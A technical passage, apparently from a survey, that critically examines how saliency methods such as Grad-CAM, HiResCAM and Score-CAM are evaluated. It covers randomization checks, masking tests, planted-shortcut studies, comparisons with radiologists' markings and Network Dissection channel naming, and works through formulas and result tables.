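A poor score here is weak evidence against Grad-CAM because the entropy ignores where the values lie. A map with one bright cell and seven dark ones has an entropy of 0.38. If randomization moves the bright cell to the opposite corner, the entropy is still 0.38 and the score is zero, even though the map now marks a different place, which is the change that matters most for a claim about position.

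Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, by checking whether scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. One of the new versions scored highest in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, but often by less than a standard deviation, and no version exceeded 0.74. Every explanation method they examined changed at least somewhat under randomization, so if any change counts as a pass, guided backpropagation passes too.

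### What passing and failing imply

If randomizing the weights changes which positions the network uses, a faithful map must change too. A map that stays the same in these tests is therefore unfaithful, unless the randomized network still uses the same positions. That can plausibly happen when the network has skip connections or the image contains a single object, so an unchanged map is the strongest evidence of unfaithfulness when all the weights are random and the image contains several things the network could use.

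A method that fails under those conditions cannot help answer questions about the trained model, such as why it made a mistake or whether it relies on the background. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that it may still show something about the architecture, which the trained and random networks share.

Passing the check implies much less than failing it. Fresh random noise passes easily because it differs every time. Grad-CAM passed the original tests, yet the algebra in the previous section shows that averaging the gradients can make it highlight a position that lowers the class score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Grad-CAM's pass is evidence that the heatmap depends on the trained weights. Checking whether the heatmap marks the positions the network used requires tests with a known answer.

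Guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the class, which experiments and theory both support, is a stronger argument against it than its similarity scores after randomization.

### Running and reporting the check

Papers that introduce a new method often report the cascading test with a single measure. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), for example, tests a wavelet-based method on ResNet-18 by plotting the rank correlation with the original map as more layers become random. The correlation falls, and the paper concludes that the method is sensitive to the model's parameters. The result supports that conclusion, but the correlation would also fall for a method that produced noisier maps.

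*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports more detail for a method that explains how similar a model finds two inputs. It gives rank correlations for four layers, with the weights shuffled in three ways:

| Order of shuffling | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the top down | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| From the bottom up | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.18 |
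| One layer at a time | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The paper takes the low values as evidence that the maps depend strongly on the model. However, shuffling layer 4 alone left the map almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.92. Either that layer has little influence on the output or the method does not capture its influence. Reporting the change in output with each correlation would distinguish these explanations.

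In satellite and aerial image classification, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) combines the efficient test with a comparison of the maps for the correct class and another class, again using SSIM. The class comparison tests sensitivity to the chosen class, which guided backpropagation lacks and randomizing weights does not test directly. For coarse heatmaps, though, SSIM has the same bias here as in the original test.

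Computing a signed rank correlation between the original grids of cells, before the ReLU and enlargement, can avoid several of these problems. It leaves out the smooth pixels that raise SSIM and keeps the evidence against the class. The randomization should also be repeated, because a map from a single draw of random weights may highlight the same object by chance. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used ten draws per layer. A report of the check should give the order of randomization, the spread over the draws, the change in the class scores and the correlation that a map of pure noise would get.

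## Checking a map against a known or measured answer

To test whether a map marks the positions the network used, an experimenter needs an answer to compare it with. They can build that answer into the network or its training data, or measure it by altering the image and recording how the output changes.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a classifier that cannot use the bottom of its input. They removed the last max pooling from VGG-16 and fixed at zero the weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer. The top 5 rows still respond to some of the image below them. A cell in the fifth row is centred about 72 pixels from the top, and its receptive field extends about 98 pixels further down, so the bottom 54 of the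 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the weights fixed at zero.

Before testing this network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simpler one mathematically. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. The linear weights for the bottom half of the feature maps are zero. All other weights are random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

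$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_c(i,j)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the image patch that position $(i,j)$ responds to, $h\times w$ is the size of the feature maps, and $h'\times w'$ is their size after pooling. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it is the same for the half the network uses and the half it ignores.

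This happens because Grad-CAM computes each channel weight from the upper half and then applies it to both halves. With random weights, the weighted sum at any position is as likely to be positive as negative. The ReLU keeps only the positive values, so the average over draws of the weights is above zero, although an unseen position is blank in about half of them. The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer, so the trained VGG is the more important test.

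For that test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower animal mostly or entirely in the unseen strip. STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. STACK-GEN uses more natural-looking images that the image generator DALL·E 3 made from prompts for one animal stacked on another.

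They scored each enlarged map $\Lambda$ by how much of it falls in the strip:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared values, so the score is not a percentage of the map's area or brightness. A uniform map would score about 49, because the strip covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

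| Method | STACK-MIX (mean ± SD) | STACK-GEN (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that maximise the class score on the masked image. Eigen-CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class.

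A score of 22.7 means that roughly 5% of the sum of squared values lies in the strip, so most of a typical Grad-CAM map is elsewhere. But the network cannot have used the lower animal, and a viewer who sees it highlighted would conclude that the network used it. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM make the same error without using gradients. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight, which supports the explanation Draelos and Carin gave for Grad-CAM's errors.

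The score is also lenient because the strip covers only the lowest three or four of the nine rows of cells that the network ignores. Brightness in the other ignored rows does not count against a method.

HiResCAM's formula guarantees its score of zero, because the gradient is zero in every row that the network ignores. LayerCAM, which was not in the comparison, would score zero for the same reason. A completely blank map would also score zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that the HiResCAM maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% is invisible to the network. The pixels in between affect the score through the receptive fields of the upper cells. HiResCAM correctly shows which cells the network used, but enlarging the map to the size of the image makes those pixels look irrelevant.

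### Planted signals

A researcher can also plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the maps reveal it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* does this by marking automobile images with a white square in the corner. The resulting network classified 98.0% of test images correctly with the square and 63.0% without it. A normally trained network classified 83.5% correctly with the square and 86.5% without it.

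When the square was present, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the corner in 100% of images, compared with 96% for a pixel-level saliency map. When the square was absent, the brightest point still fell on the corner in 92% of Grad-CAM maps and 56% of saliency maps. The textbook's explanation is that the network still relies on the corner internally. That may be right if an empty corner lowers the score for "automobile", but a Grad-CAM map is meant to show evidence for a class, and the empty corner contains no square. The peak could also come from averaging the gradients or from how convolutions treat the image border. Covering the corner of unmarked images and recording the change in score would help distinguish these explanations.

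*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found the opposite behaviour with a similar design. The network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the sheep and did not reveal the patch's role. The map may still be faithful, since the network may well have based its answer on the animal. The error was caused by the patch's absence, which a map of the image cannot highlight. The paper identified the patch by tracing the prediction back to influential training images.

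*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic study of planted signals. Working with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, the researchers planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class where it had been planted. They required a rate above 85% for a "spurious" network and below 10% for a "normal" one.

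They then made three comparisons between maps:

- On images with the signal, they compared the spurious network's map with the signal's known location. This tests whether a map can confirm a suspicion.
- On images without the signal, they compared the maps of the spurious and normal networks. If these look alike, a user who has never seen the signal has no warning.
- On images with the signal, they compared the normal network's map with that of the spurious network. If these look alike, the map raises a false alarm.

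The methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They could detect the tag and the stripes when the researcher knew what to look for, but were less effective at detecting the blur. None could conclusively detect an unknown signal, and all were prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. SmoothGrad maps did not help them detect the shortcut, even when the researchers told them about possible signals.

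The study did not include Grad-CAM, so it does not measure Grad-CAM's false alarms. The problem with unknown signals probably applies to Grad-CAM too, as the sheep example suggests. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, proposing a common scale for different types of explanation and arguing that some may reveal unknown signals. When someone already suspects a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend making the map on images that contain the signal and for the class the signal accompanies.

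### Deletion, insertion and average drop

For most networks, no one knows in advance which parts of an image matter to the prediction, so researchers measure this by masking parts of the image. In the deletion test, they replace pixels or patches in order, starting with those the map scores highest, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map ranks the regions well, the probability falls early and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

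Suppose an image has four regions and the map ranks them A, B, C, D. The table shows the class probability after each step, and the result for a map that ranks the regions in reverse.

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| Deletion, D first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, A first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

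Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the first area is

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

The last two rows contain the same numbers in opposite order. Restoring A, then B, then C produces the same partly masked images as deleting D, then C, then B, if both tests fill the masked regions the same way. A map's insertion area therefore equals the deletion area of the reversed map. Deletion mainly tests whether the network needs the brightest regions, while insertion mainly tests whether those regions are enough.

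Average drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced with Grad-CAM++, masks the image only once. The software multiplies the image by the normalized map and compares the new class probability $q_i$ with the original $p_i$ over $N$ images:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; p_i - q_i)}{p_i}$$

If masking lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop for that image is 33%. A smaller drop is better. A companion score gives the percentage of images whose probability rises.

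Deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking of the regions, while average drop also depends on how much of the image the map leaves visible, so it favours broad maps. For example, a map with the value 1 everywhere explains nothing, but it leaves the image intact and gets a perfect average drop of zero.

A method can also optimise these scores directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, describe search methods that try masks and keep the regions that best preserve the class probability. The simplest version adds the most useful region at each step. For an image with 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes. Gu, Wang and colleagues also search for a small set of regions that work well together, because a region may be useful only in combination with others.

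Search-based methods perform best on insertion and deletion, as expected, since they optimise such scores. Their results show how the network responds to partly masked images, so for these methods a high masking score is weak evidence that the map describes how the network processed the original photograph.

### A sharper map with worse scores

A test on a sign-language classifier shows why a map's sharpness is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet, with 96.37% accuracy. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 test images, filling in deleted pixels from a blurred copy of the image. As a control, they ranked pixels at random.

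| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% | – |
| Images with higher probability (higher is better) | 7.50% | 0.50% | – |

The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and closely followed the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Grad-CAM did better on every measure, although many viewers would probably prefer the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, some of which the Grad-CAM++ maps leave out.

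The average drop exaggerates the difference because a compact map hides more of the image. The deletion and insertion areas are better evidence because they depend only on the pixel ranking. On both measures, Grad-CAM ranks the pixels better for this network, though there are no confidence intervals. Both attribution methods clearly beat the random order.

Grad-CAM++ gives the narrower map here, which is unusual because its positive weights normally widen the highlighted area. This network uses the Swish function, which allows small negative activations, so the earlier reasoning about ReLU networks may not apply.

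*AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases, reports the same ordering, with an average drop of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++. However, its test procedure and much of its wording match those of the sign-language study, so it adds little independent support.

### Masked images are unlike the training images

A photograph with a black square in it is unlike the images most classifiers were trained on. A drop in the probability may therefore come from the loss of evidence or from the network's response to the square itself. An edge of the square might even increase the score for another class.

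The same objection applies to the occlusion maps that Selvaraju and colleagues used as their reference. A grey or black patch can change the score for reasons unrelated to what it covers. Occlusion also covers only one patch at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence. If either of a car's two wheels is enough for the network, covering one may leave the score unchanged, and the map will then mark neither wheel as important. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion may therefore be low partly because of faults in the occlusion maps.

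One alternative is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training images and retrain the network, so that it gets used to masked images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recounts that several methods performed about as well as random rankings in this test. But retraining produces a new network that may learn to use different evidence, so the result no longer describes the network the map was meant to explain.

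Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the filling affects the deletion test on breast MRI scans. They trained a vision transformer to classify scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, then ran the test on 116 scans. They replaced patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which needs no filling because it removes a patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of their rankings, where lower is better.

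| Ranking | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through the transformer's layers and weights it by gradients. It ranked first with black filling, Grad-CAM ranked first with minimum-intensity and white filling, and the two tied with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend on the replacement strategy. However, the two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.010, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap for every strategy.

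The filling had a much larger effect on how far the methods outperformed random masking. Grad-CAM's lead was 0.008 with black filling and 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random with black filling but clearly better with attention masking. Black filling left little room for a good map to do better than random, because blacking out even randomly chosen patches quickly destroyed the prediction. Someone who ran only the black-filling test might have concluded that none of the maps was informative.

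Attention masking avoids the artificial filling, but ordinary convolutional networks cannot use it. The study also covers only one task and one network, which was right on 57% of the test scans. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this transformer, so its weak result does not contradict the guarantee.

The result of a masking test also depends on the network being tested. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) ran masking tests on detectors of AI-generated images and required each method to beat the best trivial control map. No method did so on a detector that called 96 of 100 edited frames real, but most of the same methods did on another detector. Masking tests can measure little when a network's output hardly changes, so a method's failure on such a network is not evidence of a general fault.

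*Explaining AI-Image Detection* also requires the advantage over the control to be reported with an interval and to hold for more than one kind of masking. By this standard, the breast-scan results would distinguish Grad-CAM from random masking for most ways of filling the masked areas, but not from Gradient Attention Rollout.

### Maps for two classes on the same image

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM as a class-discriminative method and illustrated this with a photograph in which it highlights the cat for one class and the dog for the other. Williamson and colleagues tested this property on ordinary photographs when they introduced CASE. For each image, they made maps for the network's two most probable classes, selected the brightest 5% of pixels in each map, and measured how many pixels the two selections shared.

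They drew 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. This standard is lenient because two random selections of 5% of an image's pixels would overlap by only about 5%. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 means a pass.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalization |
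|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Williamson and colleagues conclude that many popular methods give nearly identical explanations whichever class the user asks about, but their test supports a weaker claim. Failing to show that the overlap is below half does not show that the maps are identical, and Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. A p-value of 1 is more informative because it means most overlaps were well above 50%. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the two Grad-CAM maps usually shared most of their brightest pixels.

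A pass can also be misleading. Score-CAM passed on ResNet-50, but Williamson and colleagues note that the regions it selected were often identical or absent. If one of the maps is blank, the overlap is low even though the blank map contains no information about its class.

These results are compatible with the cat and dog example because the tests compare different kinds of class pairs. In a photograph of one dog, the two most probable classes are often similar breeds, and both may depend on the dog's head. Selvaraju and colleagues compared objects in different places, and Rebuffi and colleagues, who found negatively correlated maps, compared the most and least probable classes. The overlap test is also coarse. A ResNet-50 map has 7×7 cells, so the brightest 5% of pixels cover only about two and a half cells, and two maps with the same peak will overlap heavily even if they differ everywhere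 else.

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's map at the last convolutional layer also matches CAM's exact division of the class score among cells. If two classes have similar maps at that layer, most of the positive evidence for each class comes from the same cells. The maps are faithful, but they do not explain why one class scored higher than the other.

For example, in five images that the sign-language classifier misclassified, Ahmed and Syfullah found that the maps for the correct and predicted signs fell on the same hand. The map for the correct sign was concentrated on the fingers that distinguish it, while the map for the predicted sign was broader. One would expect similar maps when two signs differ only in the position of a finger.

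The DenseNet results depended on the layer. At the last convolution, every method passed. Williamson and colleagues found fewer than 20 active channels per class there on average, and suggest that this small, selective set makes the maps class-specific. But that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach DenseNet-201's classifier, so its maps leave out most of the evidence. At the final normalization layer, which includes all the channels, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. The distinct maps at the earlier layer may therefore give a less complete account of the decision.

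Williamson and colleagues also covered the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much confidence in the predicted class fell. On ResNet-50, the mean drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which was not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE there, but in its table Grad-CAM++ has the lowest drop, at 0.102. The two tests can rank methods differently, so neither can replace the other.

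In the breast MRI study, class information improved Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues compared the ordinary map for one class with a version averaged over all three classes. With attention masking, the deletion area (lower is better) was 0.336 for the ordinary map and 0.475 for the averaged one, close to the 0.512 for random masking. They used absolute gradients for the averaged version, so some of the loss may come from mixing evidence for and against each class. Still, the result suggests that much of the ordinary map's value in that network was specific to the class.

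### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what an expert would mark. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. For 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, it checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined. The point fell inside for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked one representative point themselves, it fell inside the region 88.8% of the time.

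The results varied widely by finding. The DenseNet map's peak was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Vietnam. An enlarged heart fills a large and predictable part of the image, so even a map that was the same for every patient would often peak in the right place.

Agreement with radiologists measures whether the network's evidence is where a doctor would look, not whether the map shows that evidence correctly. The DenseNet, for example, ends in global average pooling, and Chapagai and colleagues call the map of such a network an exact rearrangement of the class score. When the map's peak misses the lesion, the network may have used a shortcut or the surrounding tissue, or its receptive fields may have carried evidence from the lesion into a neighbouring cell. In either case, moving the peak onto the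 lesion would make the map agree better with radiologists but describe the network less accurately.

Conversely, a heatmap might cover a lesion because the lesion is bright or because the method favours the centre of the image, even though the network relies on a hospital tag. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes the related argument that training a network with a penalty on its maps can bring them closer to the annotations without making them more faithful.

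Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right when its map looks plausible. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest and used this to separate correct positive predictions from false alarms. A score of 0.5 is chance level. For the DenseNet, the maps scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Vietnam. The distance between the network's output and its decision threshold, which needs no map, scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685.

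Adding the map to a detector that already used the network's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. In Vietnam, it made the DenseNet's detector worse, because concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Vietnam. Both networks had passed the weight randomization test, so their maps depended on what the networks had learned.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests agreement and faithfulness separately. It tests agreement by comparing each heatmap with radiologists' markings, and with shifted and randomly placed boxes to rule out agreement by chance. It tests faithfulness by covering the image one 16×16 patch at a time, in 256 forward passes, to check whether the highlighted patches affect the output. Every medical vision-language model it examined failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed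 them all.

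## Naming channels and the evidence that they are meaningful units

People who read a heatmap usually want to know what the network found in the bright region as well as where the region is. Naming the channels behind the map can add this information by labeling a bright patch with a word such as "snow" or "wheel". This works only if a single channel represents a recognizable concept, and the toy cat and car network in the first section showed that a heatmap can look the same whether or not that is true.

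### Remixing the channels

Before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM's value at a position is the inner product of two lists, the channel weights $\alpha$ and the activations $f(x,y)$ of all the channels at that position. Suppose an engineer replaces the channels with mixtures of them, $f' = Qf$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, and changes the rest of the network so that it first undoes the mixing. Every image gets the same class scores as before. By the chain rule, the channel weights become $\alpha' = (Q^{-1})^{T}\alpha$, so that

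$$\alpha'^{T} f'(x,y) = \alpha^{T} Q^{-1} Q\, f(x,y) = \alpha^{T} f(x,y)$$

and the heatmap is unchanged too.

For example, suppose two channels have weights 1 and −1, and their activations are (2, 0) at one position and (1, 1) at another. The map is 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. If we replace the channels with their sum and difference, the activations become (2, 2) and (2, 0), the weights become 0 and 1, and the map is still 2 and 0.

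This change alters the ranking of the channels, although the scores and the heatmap stay the same. In the first version, channel 1 counts for the class and channel 2 counts against it. In the second, the sum has no effect and only the difference affects the score. If the channels had names, an explanation in words would change completely. A ranking of channels therefore requires the channels to be meaningful, which the heatmap does not.

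HiResCAM's map is also unchanged by remixing, because it takes the same kind of inner product at each position without averaging the gradients first. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM maps can change because these methods remove negative gradients channel by channel. If the derivatives in the example are 1 and −1 at both positions, LayerCAM gives 2 and 1 with the original channels but 2 and 0 with the remixed ones. Score-CAM maps can also change, because the method makes a separate mask from each feature map. For these three methods, even the heatmap depends on treating the channels as the units.

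### Explanations in words

In the journal version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use the channel weights to explain predictions in words. Their network is a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They name the channels of its last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, described below. For each image, they list the names of the five channels with the highest weights for the predicted class and the five with the lowest. They interpret a high weight as a sign that the presence of the named thing raises the class score, and a strongly negative weight as a sign that its absence raises the score.

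For a bookstore, the channels with the highest weights had names such as "book" and "shelf", and those with the lowest had names such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car". In a failure case, the network predicted "elevator door" and the heatmap highlighted the door, but the word "door" was missing from the explanation. None of the channels that detect doors passed the naming method's IoU cut-off, which Selvaraju and colleagues set at 0.05 to suppress noisy names. A word may therefore be missing because of the naming method rather than the network.

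The negative words name things that would lower the score if they appeared in the image, but they may have had little effect on this prediction. A bookstore photograph contains no sky or road, so the channels for these things are probably almost inactive, and an inactive channel adds nothing to the map whatever its weight.

The words also describe the class more than the individual photograph. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) computed Grad-CAM's channel weights for 10,000 images of animals in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The average rank correlation was 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes. Two photographs of the same kind of scene are therefore likely to get similar lists. In a ResNet with global average pooling, the channel weights for a class are the same for every image, so the ten words would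 also be the same.

Ranking channels by Grad-CAM weight alone has another problem, even without mixing. In a network with ReLUs, multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The channel's activations become ten times larger and its Grad-CAM weight ten times smaller, so the channel may drop out of the top five even though its effect on the output is the same.

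Ranking channels by the product of weight and activation avoids this problem and leaves out silent channels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) does this with a linear classifier of human activities that takes the last feature maps of a ResNet-152 as input. The class score is the sum of the products $w_k x_k$, where $x_k$ is the summed activation of channel $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, so the channels with the largest products contributed most to the score. For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top channels were named "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". In another photograph, the classifier mistook gardening for cutting vegetables, and one of the top channels had responded to the ground as if it were a table.

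These lists give a plausible explanation of the mistake, which a heatmap could not do. But remixing the channels would change the products too, so this ranking also depends on the channels being the right units.

### How Network Dissection names a channel

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each channel as a tool for outlining one kind of thing and measure how well it does this. The method has seven steps:

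1. Collect images with labelled concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five datasets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.
2. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's feature maps.
3. Find the activation threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
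4. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation.
5. Keep the region above the threshold as the channel's mask.
6. Compare the masks with the labelled regions of every concept.
7. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

If $M_k$ is the mask of channel $k$ on an image and $L_c$ the labelled region of concept $c$, the score is

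$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where the sums run over the images that have labels of the concept's category. For example, if the masks cover 10,000 pixels in total, the labelled horses cover 15,000 and the two overlap in 5,000, the IoU is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe channels for buses and airplanes that score above 0.25 as good detectors. A channel needs less than a sixth of that to get a name, and the next section discusses what such a low cut-off lets through.

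The method needs no gradients or training, but it can only find concepts that are in its collection. Zhou and colleagues note that it would miss "the corner of a room". It would also miss a channel that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, because the response would cover too little of each labelled chair.

The names also depend on the activation threshold. In AlexNet, two channels that matched paintings and horses at the usual threshold both best matched the colour brown at a looser one. Zhou and colleagues prefer the stricter threshold because it shows what a channel responds to most specifically. The resulting name describes the channel's strongest responses, but the network and Grad-CAM also use the weaker ones.

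### How well the names fit

To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images for each channel of an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier set of 205 scene types. The images had the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and workers judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 194 counted as interpretable because workers accepted a description written by people. For these channels, workers accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

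The quality of the names also varied with the type of concept. In the last layer, workers accepted 75% of the names for objects but only 39% for textures. All these figures exclude the 62 channels for which people had found no acceptable description. The workers also saw only each channel's strongest responses.

A test on unfamiliar images provides better evidence. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They replaced the hand-made labels with a segmentation model that recognises 1,825 concepts, and used the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. One channel matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training data had no airplane label, only scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". They then used that channel's peak activation alone to pick out airplanes among the 1,000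 object classes of ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, and achieved a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where 50% is chance.

The result shows that a channel can still respond to an object in new surroundings and can be a useful detector even with a modest IoU. But Bau and colleagues chose this channel as an example, so the result does not show how many of the other 511 channels would do as well.

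### Which networks have nameable channels

Network Dissection summarizes a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts that match at least one channel. Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided each count by the layer's number of channels, VGG came first. They acknowledge that the plain count may favour large networks, because a layer with 2,048 channels has more chances to match a concept than one with 512.

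In the 2020 study's VGG-16, channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The ratio of different concepts to channels was therefore 93 to 512, or about 18%. The share of channels with a name is higher, because several channels can match the same concept.

The training task affects which concepts appear. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help identify it. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these, trained to colour in grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors because its input had no colour. These patterns suggest that the names reflect something the network learned rather than chance matches with a long list of concepts.

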